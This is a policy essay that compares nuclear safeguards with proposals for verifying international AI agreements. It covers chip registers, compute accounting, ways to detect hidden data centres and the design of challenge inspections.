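Researchers designing international agreements on artificial intelligence face a similar problem, with computer chips in place of uranium. Most of their proposals would have states report their AI chips and let inspectors check the reports. Inspectors could account for every reported chip and still miss a building full of chips that the state did not report.

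### Why the proposals count chips

Developers need *compute*, or computing power, to train and run an AI model. They get it from specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity and cooling the chips need.

Chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set in minutes, and a skilled researcher can work in almost any country, but an AI chip is a physical object that only a few companies know how to make. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model could be. They expect later agreements may also have to cover how developers refine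 and run models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Four of them cap the compute for a single training run, at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, which suggests how uncertain the danger point is. Such a cap plays roughly the same role as the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, since it sets how large a violation verifiers must be able to detect.

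All of these are still proposals, and as far as is publicly known, no such agreement is in force. So unlike in Iran, there are no inspection records to learn from. The evidence comes from design studies and American export controls on chips.

### How verifiers would check declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could be disguised as a permitted job in a data centre that verifiers know about, or it could run in one they don't know about.

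The simplest tool is a register in which each operator would list its chips, their owner and their location, and update the entry whenever a chip changed hands. Inspectors would then check on site that a random sample of the listed chips was there, and install cameras to detect any removals. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a regulator could set up such a register in less than a year. The difficulty is political, because states would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

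Chips could also report their location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds must come from a chip at most 600 km away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a machine somewhere else can then send the signed replies.

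A chip's location does not show what it is computing, so researchers propose *compute accounting*, which works rather like a material balance. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator declares its jobs, and verifiers confirm jobs that used 7 million chip-hours, leaving 200,000 unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its top speed in the arithmetic common in training, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 694,000 chip-hours, too many to hide in the unexplained 200,000. But four such data centres would have 800,000 unexplained chip-hours between them, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

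Verifiers could confirm a declared job by re-running parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also intercept the data passing between chips, or measure how much power the chips draw.

| Method | What it would confirm | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Register, visits and cameras | Declared chips are where the owner says | Technically possible now |
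| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | At least two years away in a 2024 estimate |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data a chip used | Some are in common use, but not secure enough against a state |
| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic matches the declared job | Suitable devices and analysis still need development |
| Power sensors and partial re-running | Declared jobs account for the chips' whole activity | Unsolved technical problems, and no trusted data centres yet |
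| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the above, and possibly hidden sites | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research advances. Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions as unfinished in 2026, but they are confident about declared chips because there is a crude fallback. Unlike enriched uranium, chips can be switched off, so if verifiers cannot tell what a data centre is doing, its operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, and verifiers can check that they stay off.

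### The inference that fails in both cases

Inspectors could keep an inventory for each declared data centre with the same arithmetic they use for uranium:

Chips unaccounted for = opening count + deliveries − removals − closing count

If the register lists 10,000 chips, 2,000 arrive, 500 leave and inspectors count 11,500, nothing is missing. Chips are easier to account for than the powder at a fuel plant because they have serial numbers and do not stick to equipment. Any difference between the expected count and the actual one therefore calls for an explanation.

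Suppose the state runs another 100,000 chips in a different town and has never registered them. As with the second fuel plant, the result does not change, because the hidden chips appear in none of the four terms. Their chip-hours are also missing from the compute accounts.

| | Nuclear safeguards | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What a state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | AI chips and the data centres that hold them |
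| How inspectors check it | Material balance, sampling, seals and cameras | Chip inventory, compute accounts, sampling and cameras |
| Cheating inside a declared site | Undeclared uranium in a declared reactor | A forbidden training run disguised as permitted work |
| Cheating outside declared sites | A hidden enrichment plant | A hidden cluster of chips |
| What a clean result supports | The state has not diverted declared material | Declared chips are present and doing declared work |
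| What it does not support | The state has no other material | The state has no other chips |

A state with a secret site has a strong reason to keep its declared sites compliant, so even a long run of clean inspections does little to distinguish it from an honest state. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if verifiers cannot find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

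The inventory can reveal when a state moves chips from a registered data centre to a secret site, because the data centre's count will fall short, as a declared store's does when uranium is taken from it. A careful violator would therefore get its chips from a source the register does not cover, as Iran did when it secretly imported uranium in 1991.

### A hidden cluster of 100,000

Counts of AI chips give some indication of how much a state could hide this way. Koopmanschap and Barten count about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them, and have identified the facilities that house 15%. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and two of them need correcting.

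The 20.2 million figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is measured in *H100-equivalents*, not physical chips. This unit compares each chip's peak speed with an H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) supports this reading, since it equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the world total. The 15% is a share of an earlier, smaller total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. The same sites would make up 12% of 20.2 million. Epoch AI has since extended its list to 96 data centres, so the share it has located is probably higher now.

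Governments could declare 99.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute and still leave out a cluster of 100,000. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 was exactly that size, and it was the most powerful AI data centre Epoch AI had recorded.

The next table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach the proposed ceilings, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.

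| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20.2 million | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |

A lower ceiling requires a much more complete declaration. Verifiers could largely ignore clusters of 10,000 chips if the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP, a declaration that covered 99.995% of the world's compute could still omit a cluster able to break the agreement within a month.

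The world total somewhat understates how noticeable a hidden cluster would be, because each state declares only its own chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares are applied to the world total of 20.2 million, a cluster of 100,000 would be about 0.7% of the American stock but 5% of the Chinese stock. Verifiers would notice a 5% gap more easily, provided they had a reliable figure for how many chips the country should have.

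Public estimates are not good enough for that. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. This error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of the hidden cluster in the example.

The 4.5 million without a named owner also does not amount to 45 hidden clusters. About 1.1 million of it belongs to Chinese buyers whom Epoch counts as one group. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the owners of the rest include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of it, leaving on the order of a million. Knowing who owns compute does not establish where it is, so some of the 15.7 million with known owners could also be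 in places that no verifier has seen.

Chips have already gone missing on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite US export restrictions, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

One case in the report resembles a failed inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the cluster in the example. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. But the gap was found only because someone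 could compare the chips on site with import figures. If the chips had arrived without any record, the count of 86,000 would have looked complete. Even with the records, the count did not show where the missing chips were.

### How chips differ from uranium

The greatest advantage that verifiers of AI compute would have is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce the leading chips. Verifiers could register each new chip at these factories, before any state could leave it out of a declaration.

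Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by subtracting the number a state declares from the number that factories shipped to it. The difference would include any hidden chips. The IAEA has never had a comparable supply total for uranium, which states can mine at home. Iran also learned to make every part of a centrifuge itself, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for the next few years.

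The advantage has limits. China already makes some of its own AI chips, so verifiers there would depend on access to factories controlled by the government they were checking. Registration at the factory also would not cover the millions of chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of these, and sellers' files may trace a chip only as far as a broker. The initial declaration would therefore be the weak point, as it was in North Korea. If verifiers then tracked every new chip, they would have to find the hidden ones only once, and that stock, unlike a uranium stockpile, would slowly wear out.

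Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and Epoch AI estimates that 50 megawatts would supply a small city such as Albany, New York. A site that size needs power lines or its own generators, as well as cooling equipment that is hard to disguise, none of which Iran's centrifuge workshop in Tehran needed.

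A violator can avoid this by giving up some speed. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Twenty of them would hold the example's 100,000 chips, and each centre would draw only about five megawatts. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would therefore monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A threshold that low is harder to evade, but it gives verifiers a vast number of small sites to check.

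Inspectors who arrive after the chips have been removed will find much less than the IAEA did in Iran, because uranium particles can survive a renovation or years of delay, while chips leave no comparable trace. Electricity bills, computer logs and the memories of staff may show that someone ran a large cluster, but logs are easy to delete. The product, a trained model, is also easier to hide because it is a file. Its owner can copy it to another country before inspectors come, and seizing the chips will not recover it.

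Chips also have many more lawful uses than enriched uranium. Google and Meta use them to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and cloud companies rent them to thousands of customers. An unregistered room of AI chips might belong to a start-up that forgot to file a form, so finding one would prove less than finding an unreported centrifuge hall. A state could also train a model on rented chips in another country, and its own declaration could be complete without mentioning them. Verifiers would need to ask the cloud company, and the company would need to know what its customer was doing.

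The amount of compute needed for a dangerous model will also fall. The significant quantity for plutonium has been eight kilograms for decades, but better algorithms let developers reach the same AI capability with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a dangerous model halves every year while the world's stock of chips doubles. A violator who needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 12,500 in three years, and the hidden share of the world's compute would fall from 0.5% to less than 0.01%. Eventually the work might run on ordinary graphics chips, which owners would not have to register under most proposals. Verifiers could lower the ceiling, but each reduction would bring more sites and owners under inspection.

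Of these differences, the concentration of chip making and the falling need for compute matter most, because they determine whether verifiers can notice that a declaration is incomplete. The lack of traces and the many lawful uses cause trouble mainly later, once inspectors have a place to visit. For the next few years, a register that tracks chips from the factory could make a large new cluster harder to hide than Natanz was. It would help much less with chips sold before the agreement, and it would become less effective as smaller clusters became dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that finding hidden compute is the part of verification most likely to fail first. They add that research on detection may take longer to produce results than work on tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones, so they would not put all the effort into detection.

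## How undeclared AI compute could be found and inspected

Inspectors uncovered Iran's secret nuclear work because outsiders told them where to look, what they found contradicted Iran's statements, and Iran eventually let them in. Verifiers looking for hidden AI chips would likewise need declarations broad enough that a false one would contradict other records, information from outside those declarations, and a right to visit the places that information points to.

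### Records that can contradict each other

Checking the entries in a register of data centres may not reveal a site that a state has left out. An AI agreement could therefore widen its declarations, as the Additional Protocol did, by collecting records from the companies that make, sell or cool the chips or construct the buildings.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven would register where chips are and six would track production, but only three would send inspectors to the chip factories. This is a weakness, because a government that controls a factory could underreport its output to match the number of declared chips.

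Inspectors could check the number of chips a factory reports making against the parts its suppliers report shipping. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of high-speed memory. The memory makers report sending 6.6 million stacks to a plant that assembles the chips, and the plant reports one million finished chips. Those chips account for 6 million stacks, and the other 600,000 would be enough for 100,000 more chips. The plant may have scrapped faulty stacks or kept some in its warehouse, so inspectors would ask for its scrap records and count its stock. If these didn't account for the extra stacks, inspectors would know roughly how many chips to look for, but not where to look.

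Custody records can show investigators where to start looking for undeclared chips. If the seller and the buyer both report serial numbers each time chips change hands, the records might show that 1,500 servers reached a broker but never appeared in a data centre's register. Investigators could then start with the broker. US officials have tried a cruder method, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, by secretly putting location trackers in selected shipments, including Dell and Super Micro servers. A tracker can show where a shipment went only if someone chose that shipment beforehand and nobody removed the device.

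*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also proposes monitoring purchases of the equipment that data centres need. If a supplier reports delivering 100 megawatts (MW) of cooling to a building that the state describes as a furniture warehouse, verifiers have reason to question that description. The method works best for large sites. Cooling towers and the biggest chillers are economical only above 5–10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and smaller data centres buy the same models as hospitals and supermarkets.

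Building designs can help inspectors find chips hidden inside a declared data centre. The 2023 proposal warns that chips could be in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none. Inspectors would compare the drawings with the building, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They could also compare the electrical equipment with the declared chips. If a site has transformers for 100 MW but its chips and cooling need only 60 MW, the owner would have to explain the other 40 MW. It may be spare capacity for next year's chips, which is common, so inspectors would have to look inside before drawing any conclusion.

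Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres, which they expect to be hard to detect. This makes sense while a few companies make nearly all the chips. But the records come from companies, and a determined government can order its own companies to falsify them, so verifiers would still need information that the state does not supply.

### Signs of a hidden site

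| Source | What it can detect | Where it fails | Likely false alarms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Cooling equipment, building work | Below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 chips | Large buildings with similar cooling | One measured result, which does not cover disguised sites |
| Infrared images | Waste heat | No measured limit | Factories and power plants | Authors' judgement |
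| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies | Ambiguous at 10 MW, useless at 0.1 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, cold stores | Authors' estimates from counts of similar customers |
| Sound and vibration sensors | Transformers, pumps and fans | Wherever no sensor is close by | Other machinery | Authors' estimates |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | What people know or write down | Sites with few, loyal staff | Mistaken or malicious tips | Nuclear precedents |

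In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four misses are weak evidence for a 10 MW cut-off, because a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate, and they acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis.

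Cooling requirements are a reason to expect a limit of about that size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that normally serves much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on a hospital roof. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

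A limit in megawatts also allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha uses 237 MW for computing equipment equivalent to 199,000 H100s, and projects that it will use 395 MW for the equivalent of 904,000 in 2028. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and about 23,000 at the second.

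Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look for one. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that some sites are so obscure that it will find no mention of them in news, rumours or databases, and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. Yet these sites are in a country with an open press, and nobody is trying to hide most of them.

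Analysts who instead screen a whole country with satellite images will get many false alarms. Suppose they check 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are hidden data centres, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. They will have about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real finds. If electricity records independently flag 1% of innocent buildings, only about ten innocent buildings will be flagged by both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the methods for this reason and assume that their errors are independent. The errors are not entirely independent, because a cold store has both large chillers and a steady load, which could trigger both methods.

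*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising because working chips give off a lot of heat, but its usefulness depends on the satellite's resolution. Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres, so a building of 2,000 square metres covers a fifth of one pixel. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, resolves 3.5 metres and could pick out such a building. The image would still show only that the building is hot, which would not distinguish a data centre from other hot buildings, such as bakeries.

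Electricity use is harder to hide. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, 100,000 H100s would need about 100 MW, while *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure at about 150 MW. The chips alone draw about 70 MW, and the other server components and the network account for most of the rest. A power company will certainly notice a customer that large, but it may not know what the customer does. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, so a state could describe a hidden cluster as another mine.

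A hidden site drawing 10 MW would have power use similar to that of hundreds of data centres worldwide, as well as smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. At 0.1 MW, it would look like any of millions of ordinary businesses. Verifiers also need the power company to share its records, unless they install their own meters on the grid or obtain the data by espionage, both of which the 2024 proposal mentions. A state can avoid the grid by running its own generators, but these need fuel, and a new gas pipeline to a warehouse would be unusual.

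Teague and colleagues calculated roughly how detectable a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would be in an extreme hiding place, the seabed. A current of 0.17 metres a second would be enough to keep 200 MW of waste heat from warming the surface by more than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. An underwater microphone could pick up the transformers' hum from perhaps 5–20 km away, so it would probably have to be inside the state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

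Construction and repairs at sea would be easier to see. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20–30 ships can lay the power cables a site at sea needs, and trackers can follow most of them. Large clusters also need frequent repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and many faults need a technician at the rack. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where staff and deliveries attract little attention. Vibration sensors might detect an underground site, but they have to be close to it, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

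Human sources and intelligence agencies have the best record in nuclear cases. An exile group publicly revealed Natanz, and Israeli agents seized the archive that led inspectors to further sites. According to Baker and colleagues, the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. For example, if each person who knows about a site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 63% with 200 such people and 10% with 20. A government can lower these chances by choosing its staff carefully and threatening them.

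Electronic spying may add less than one would expect, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building and the operator can disconnect the whole cluster from the internet. IFP, an American think tank, still recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another state's cooperation. Governments also have to share their intelligence with inspectors. Before the Gulf War, governments knew about Iraq's centrifuge purchases and did not tell the IAEA. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it hard to verify an intelligence agency's claims. Iran used this difficulty in 2020, when it dismissed requests for access as based on fabricated evidence. Usually only a visit can settle such a dispute.

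### The right to visit a suspected site

Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include *challenge inspections*. The best-known model is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a demand amounts to an accusation, which is also why the IAEA rarely asks for special inspections.

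Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections as a way to police chips that verifiers already know about, not as a way to find hidden ones. The 2023 nuclear comparison goes a little further with "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors would search for chips in places that supposedly have none. Neither idea is much use without detailed rules. The last column of this table gives one possible set of rules, next to the IAEA's two procedures.

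| Term | Complementary access | Special inspection | Option for a suspected AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls for it | The IAEA | The Director General, and the Board if the state resists | The inspectorate, or any party within a yearly quota |
| Grounds | A question or inconsistency, or a check that a declared site has nothing undeclared | Information too poor for the IAEA to do its job | A mismatch in the records or signs from outside, or no reason within the quota |
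| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site under inspection | Consultation first, with no fixed deadline | A few hours, with inspectors at the exits |
| Secrets | Managed access | A general duty of confidentiality | Inspectors count chips without seeing data or models |
| Refusal | Other ways to satisfy the IAEA, then a special inspection | The Board, then the Security Council | A breach in itself, with consequences agreed beforehand |

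The quota is meant to make visits routine. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year without accusing the other of anything. If each party to an AI agreement had, say, 20 visits a year to places of its choice, it could use some of them on weak leads, and finding nothing would do it little harm. But 20 visits would be too few to search a country. They would cover only 2% of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example, so analysts would have to narrow the list first.

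Advance notice of an inspection matters more for chips than for uranium, because chips leave no particles behind. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If a hundred workers each removed four servers an hour, they would need about 31 hours to clear it, so 24 hours' notice would let them remove about three-quarters. Ten workers could clear 1,000 chips in about three hours. The IAEA's two-hour notice rule is therefore a better model than its 24-hour rule, but it applies only where inspectors are already on the site. An agreement could get a similar effect by stationing inspectors permanently in each country and letting them watch the exits as soon as they announce a visit. If they found an empty hall with 100 MW of cooling, the country would still need to explain it.

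The state would want to keep inspectors away from its models, data and military work. It could do so during the first stage of inspecting a suspected site, when inspectors need to establish only whether there are unregistered AI chips. They can count servers and compare serial numbers with the register while the screens are off and nearby equipment is covered. They need to know what the chips are computing only if some are unregistered, and they could seal those chips and cut their power while the two governments argue.

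Military sites would be harder to inspect. Environmental samples can detect nuclear material while revealing little else about a base, but inspectors looking for chips have no equivalent. Measuring the power supply at the fence might partly fill the gap, but a radar station also uses a lot of electricity. The parties would have to specify in the agreement whether military chips count towards the limits. If those chips don't count, a state could put its hidden cluster on a base. Teague and colleagues add that underwater surveys and permanent microphones are intrusive enough to need a clause of their own.

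Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could treat a refusal as a violation of procedure and presume that it hides a real one. This would put pressure on a state that has hidden chips, but it would also condemn a state that is protecting an unrelated secret. The presumption therefore seems fair only if the state has first had a chance to offer another way to answer the question.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation. The IAEA's last resort is the Security Council, where the United States and China, which have the most AI compute, each have a veto, so an AI agreement would need some other penalty. It could stop deliveries of new chips, which would hurt most countries but have less effect on one with its own chip factories. The other party could also stop observing its own limits, but that would probably end the agreement.

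### Objections and replies

Inspection rights cannot recover the records of chips that changed hands before the register began. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a plan for a US–China agreement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed proposal for finding these chips. The two governments would trace existing chips through customer records and site audits, and the group estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them.

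It also estimated that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China started a year before the agreement and the United States enforced its rules competently. A reader quotes the passage with this estimate under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. Today's total is about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so the range would be 20,000 to 280,000, and the hidden cluster of 100,000 falls well within it. Smugglers are thought to have taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the total, though they had more time and faced weaker enforcement.

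The group proposing the plan accepts that inspectors will miss some compute. In *Introducing Plan A*, it calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate assumes the agreement will hold back new algorithms, since hidden researchers could use any that became known. A reader asked what would stop those researchers from reinventing the forbidden algorithms. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

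Cost is a weaker objection. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, or perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. For the Omaha site, which Epoch AI values at $9 billion, that share would be $9–90 million. But this money would pay only for equipment in declared data centres. Searching for undeclared ones would cost extra, and that cost would grow as smaller clusters became dangerous.

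Governments are more likely to object on grounds of sovereignty. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess this objection, but they warn that it may stop verification before any technical limit does. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, so no world regulator would give orders to American or Chinese firms. But foreign inspectors would still need to be able to enter buildings that the government says they have no reason to inspect. Teague and colleagues argue that rejecting a clause allowing this would itself look suspicious. The suspicion would be justified for a state with something to hide, but Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol for decades and no one has found a secret bomb programme there.

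The fear of spying is well founded, because an inspector who visits a data centre learns where it is, how it gets its power and how well it is guarded. Teague and colleagues point out that governments also want to locate a rival's compute because being able to attack it would help deter the rival. Iran now cites the danger of attack as a reason not to report its uranium. The biggest sites can hardly be hidden anyway, since anyone can buy satellite images of them. For smaller sites, the inspectorate could keep the addresses to itself and tell governments only whether the count was right, although both sides would have to trust its security.

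False accusations are certain to happen because many buildings with other uses look like data centres. Letting the state answer first, as the Additional Protocol normally does, would reduce the damage and should settle most questions about a warehouse with a large electricity bill. If a question remains, inspectors can visit the site and clear the state. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme, so even a good inspection protects a state only if its accusers accept the result.

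### In the first agreement or added later

In nuclear safeguards, the wider checks of the Additional Protocol came 26 years after the basic ones and were optional. Dozens of states still don't apply them. Iran had never ratified its Protocol, so it could stop applying it in 2006, just when inspectors needed it.

There are still good reasons to start small. States might agree to a register of chips soon but argue about surprise visits for years, and a register would be better than nothing. The detection methods are also mostly untested, so detailed rules written now could be out of date before anyone used them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, includes a plan to reach the full agreement in stages.

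Delay is especially harmful with chips, however, because most hidden ones would date from before the register began. The search is most urgent in the first year or two, while sellers still have their records and brokers remember their customers. If inspectors gained the right to visit suspected sites only ten years later, the owners would have had all that time to use the chips, and most of the chips would have worn out.

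The parties could put the right of access and the consequences of refusal in the first treaty, and leave the technical details to an annex that they update as methods improve. They would have to state that neither side can suspend the annex alone, because Iran unilaterally suspended the rule on reporting new plants in 2007. Ratification would not guarantee access, as Iran has shown since June 2025, but a state that refused could no longer say it was only ending a voluntary measure.

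A state can also leave a treaty, so the drafters might make deliveries of new chips depend on continued inspections. That would give importing states a reason to stay. But if a supplier cut off chips over a trade dispute, the importing state could respond by expelling the inspectors, much as Iran curtailed inspections after American sanctions returned.
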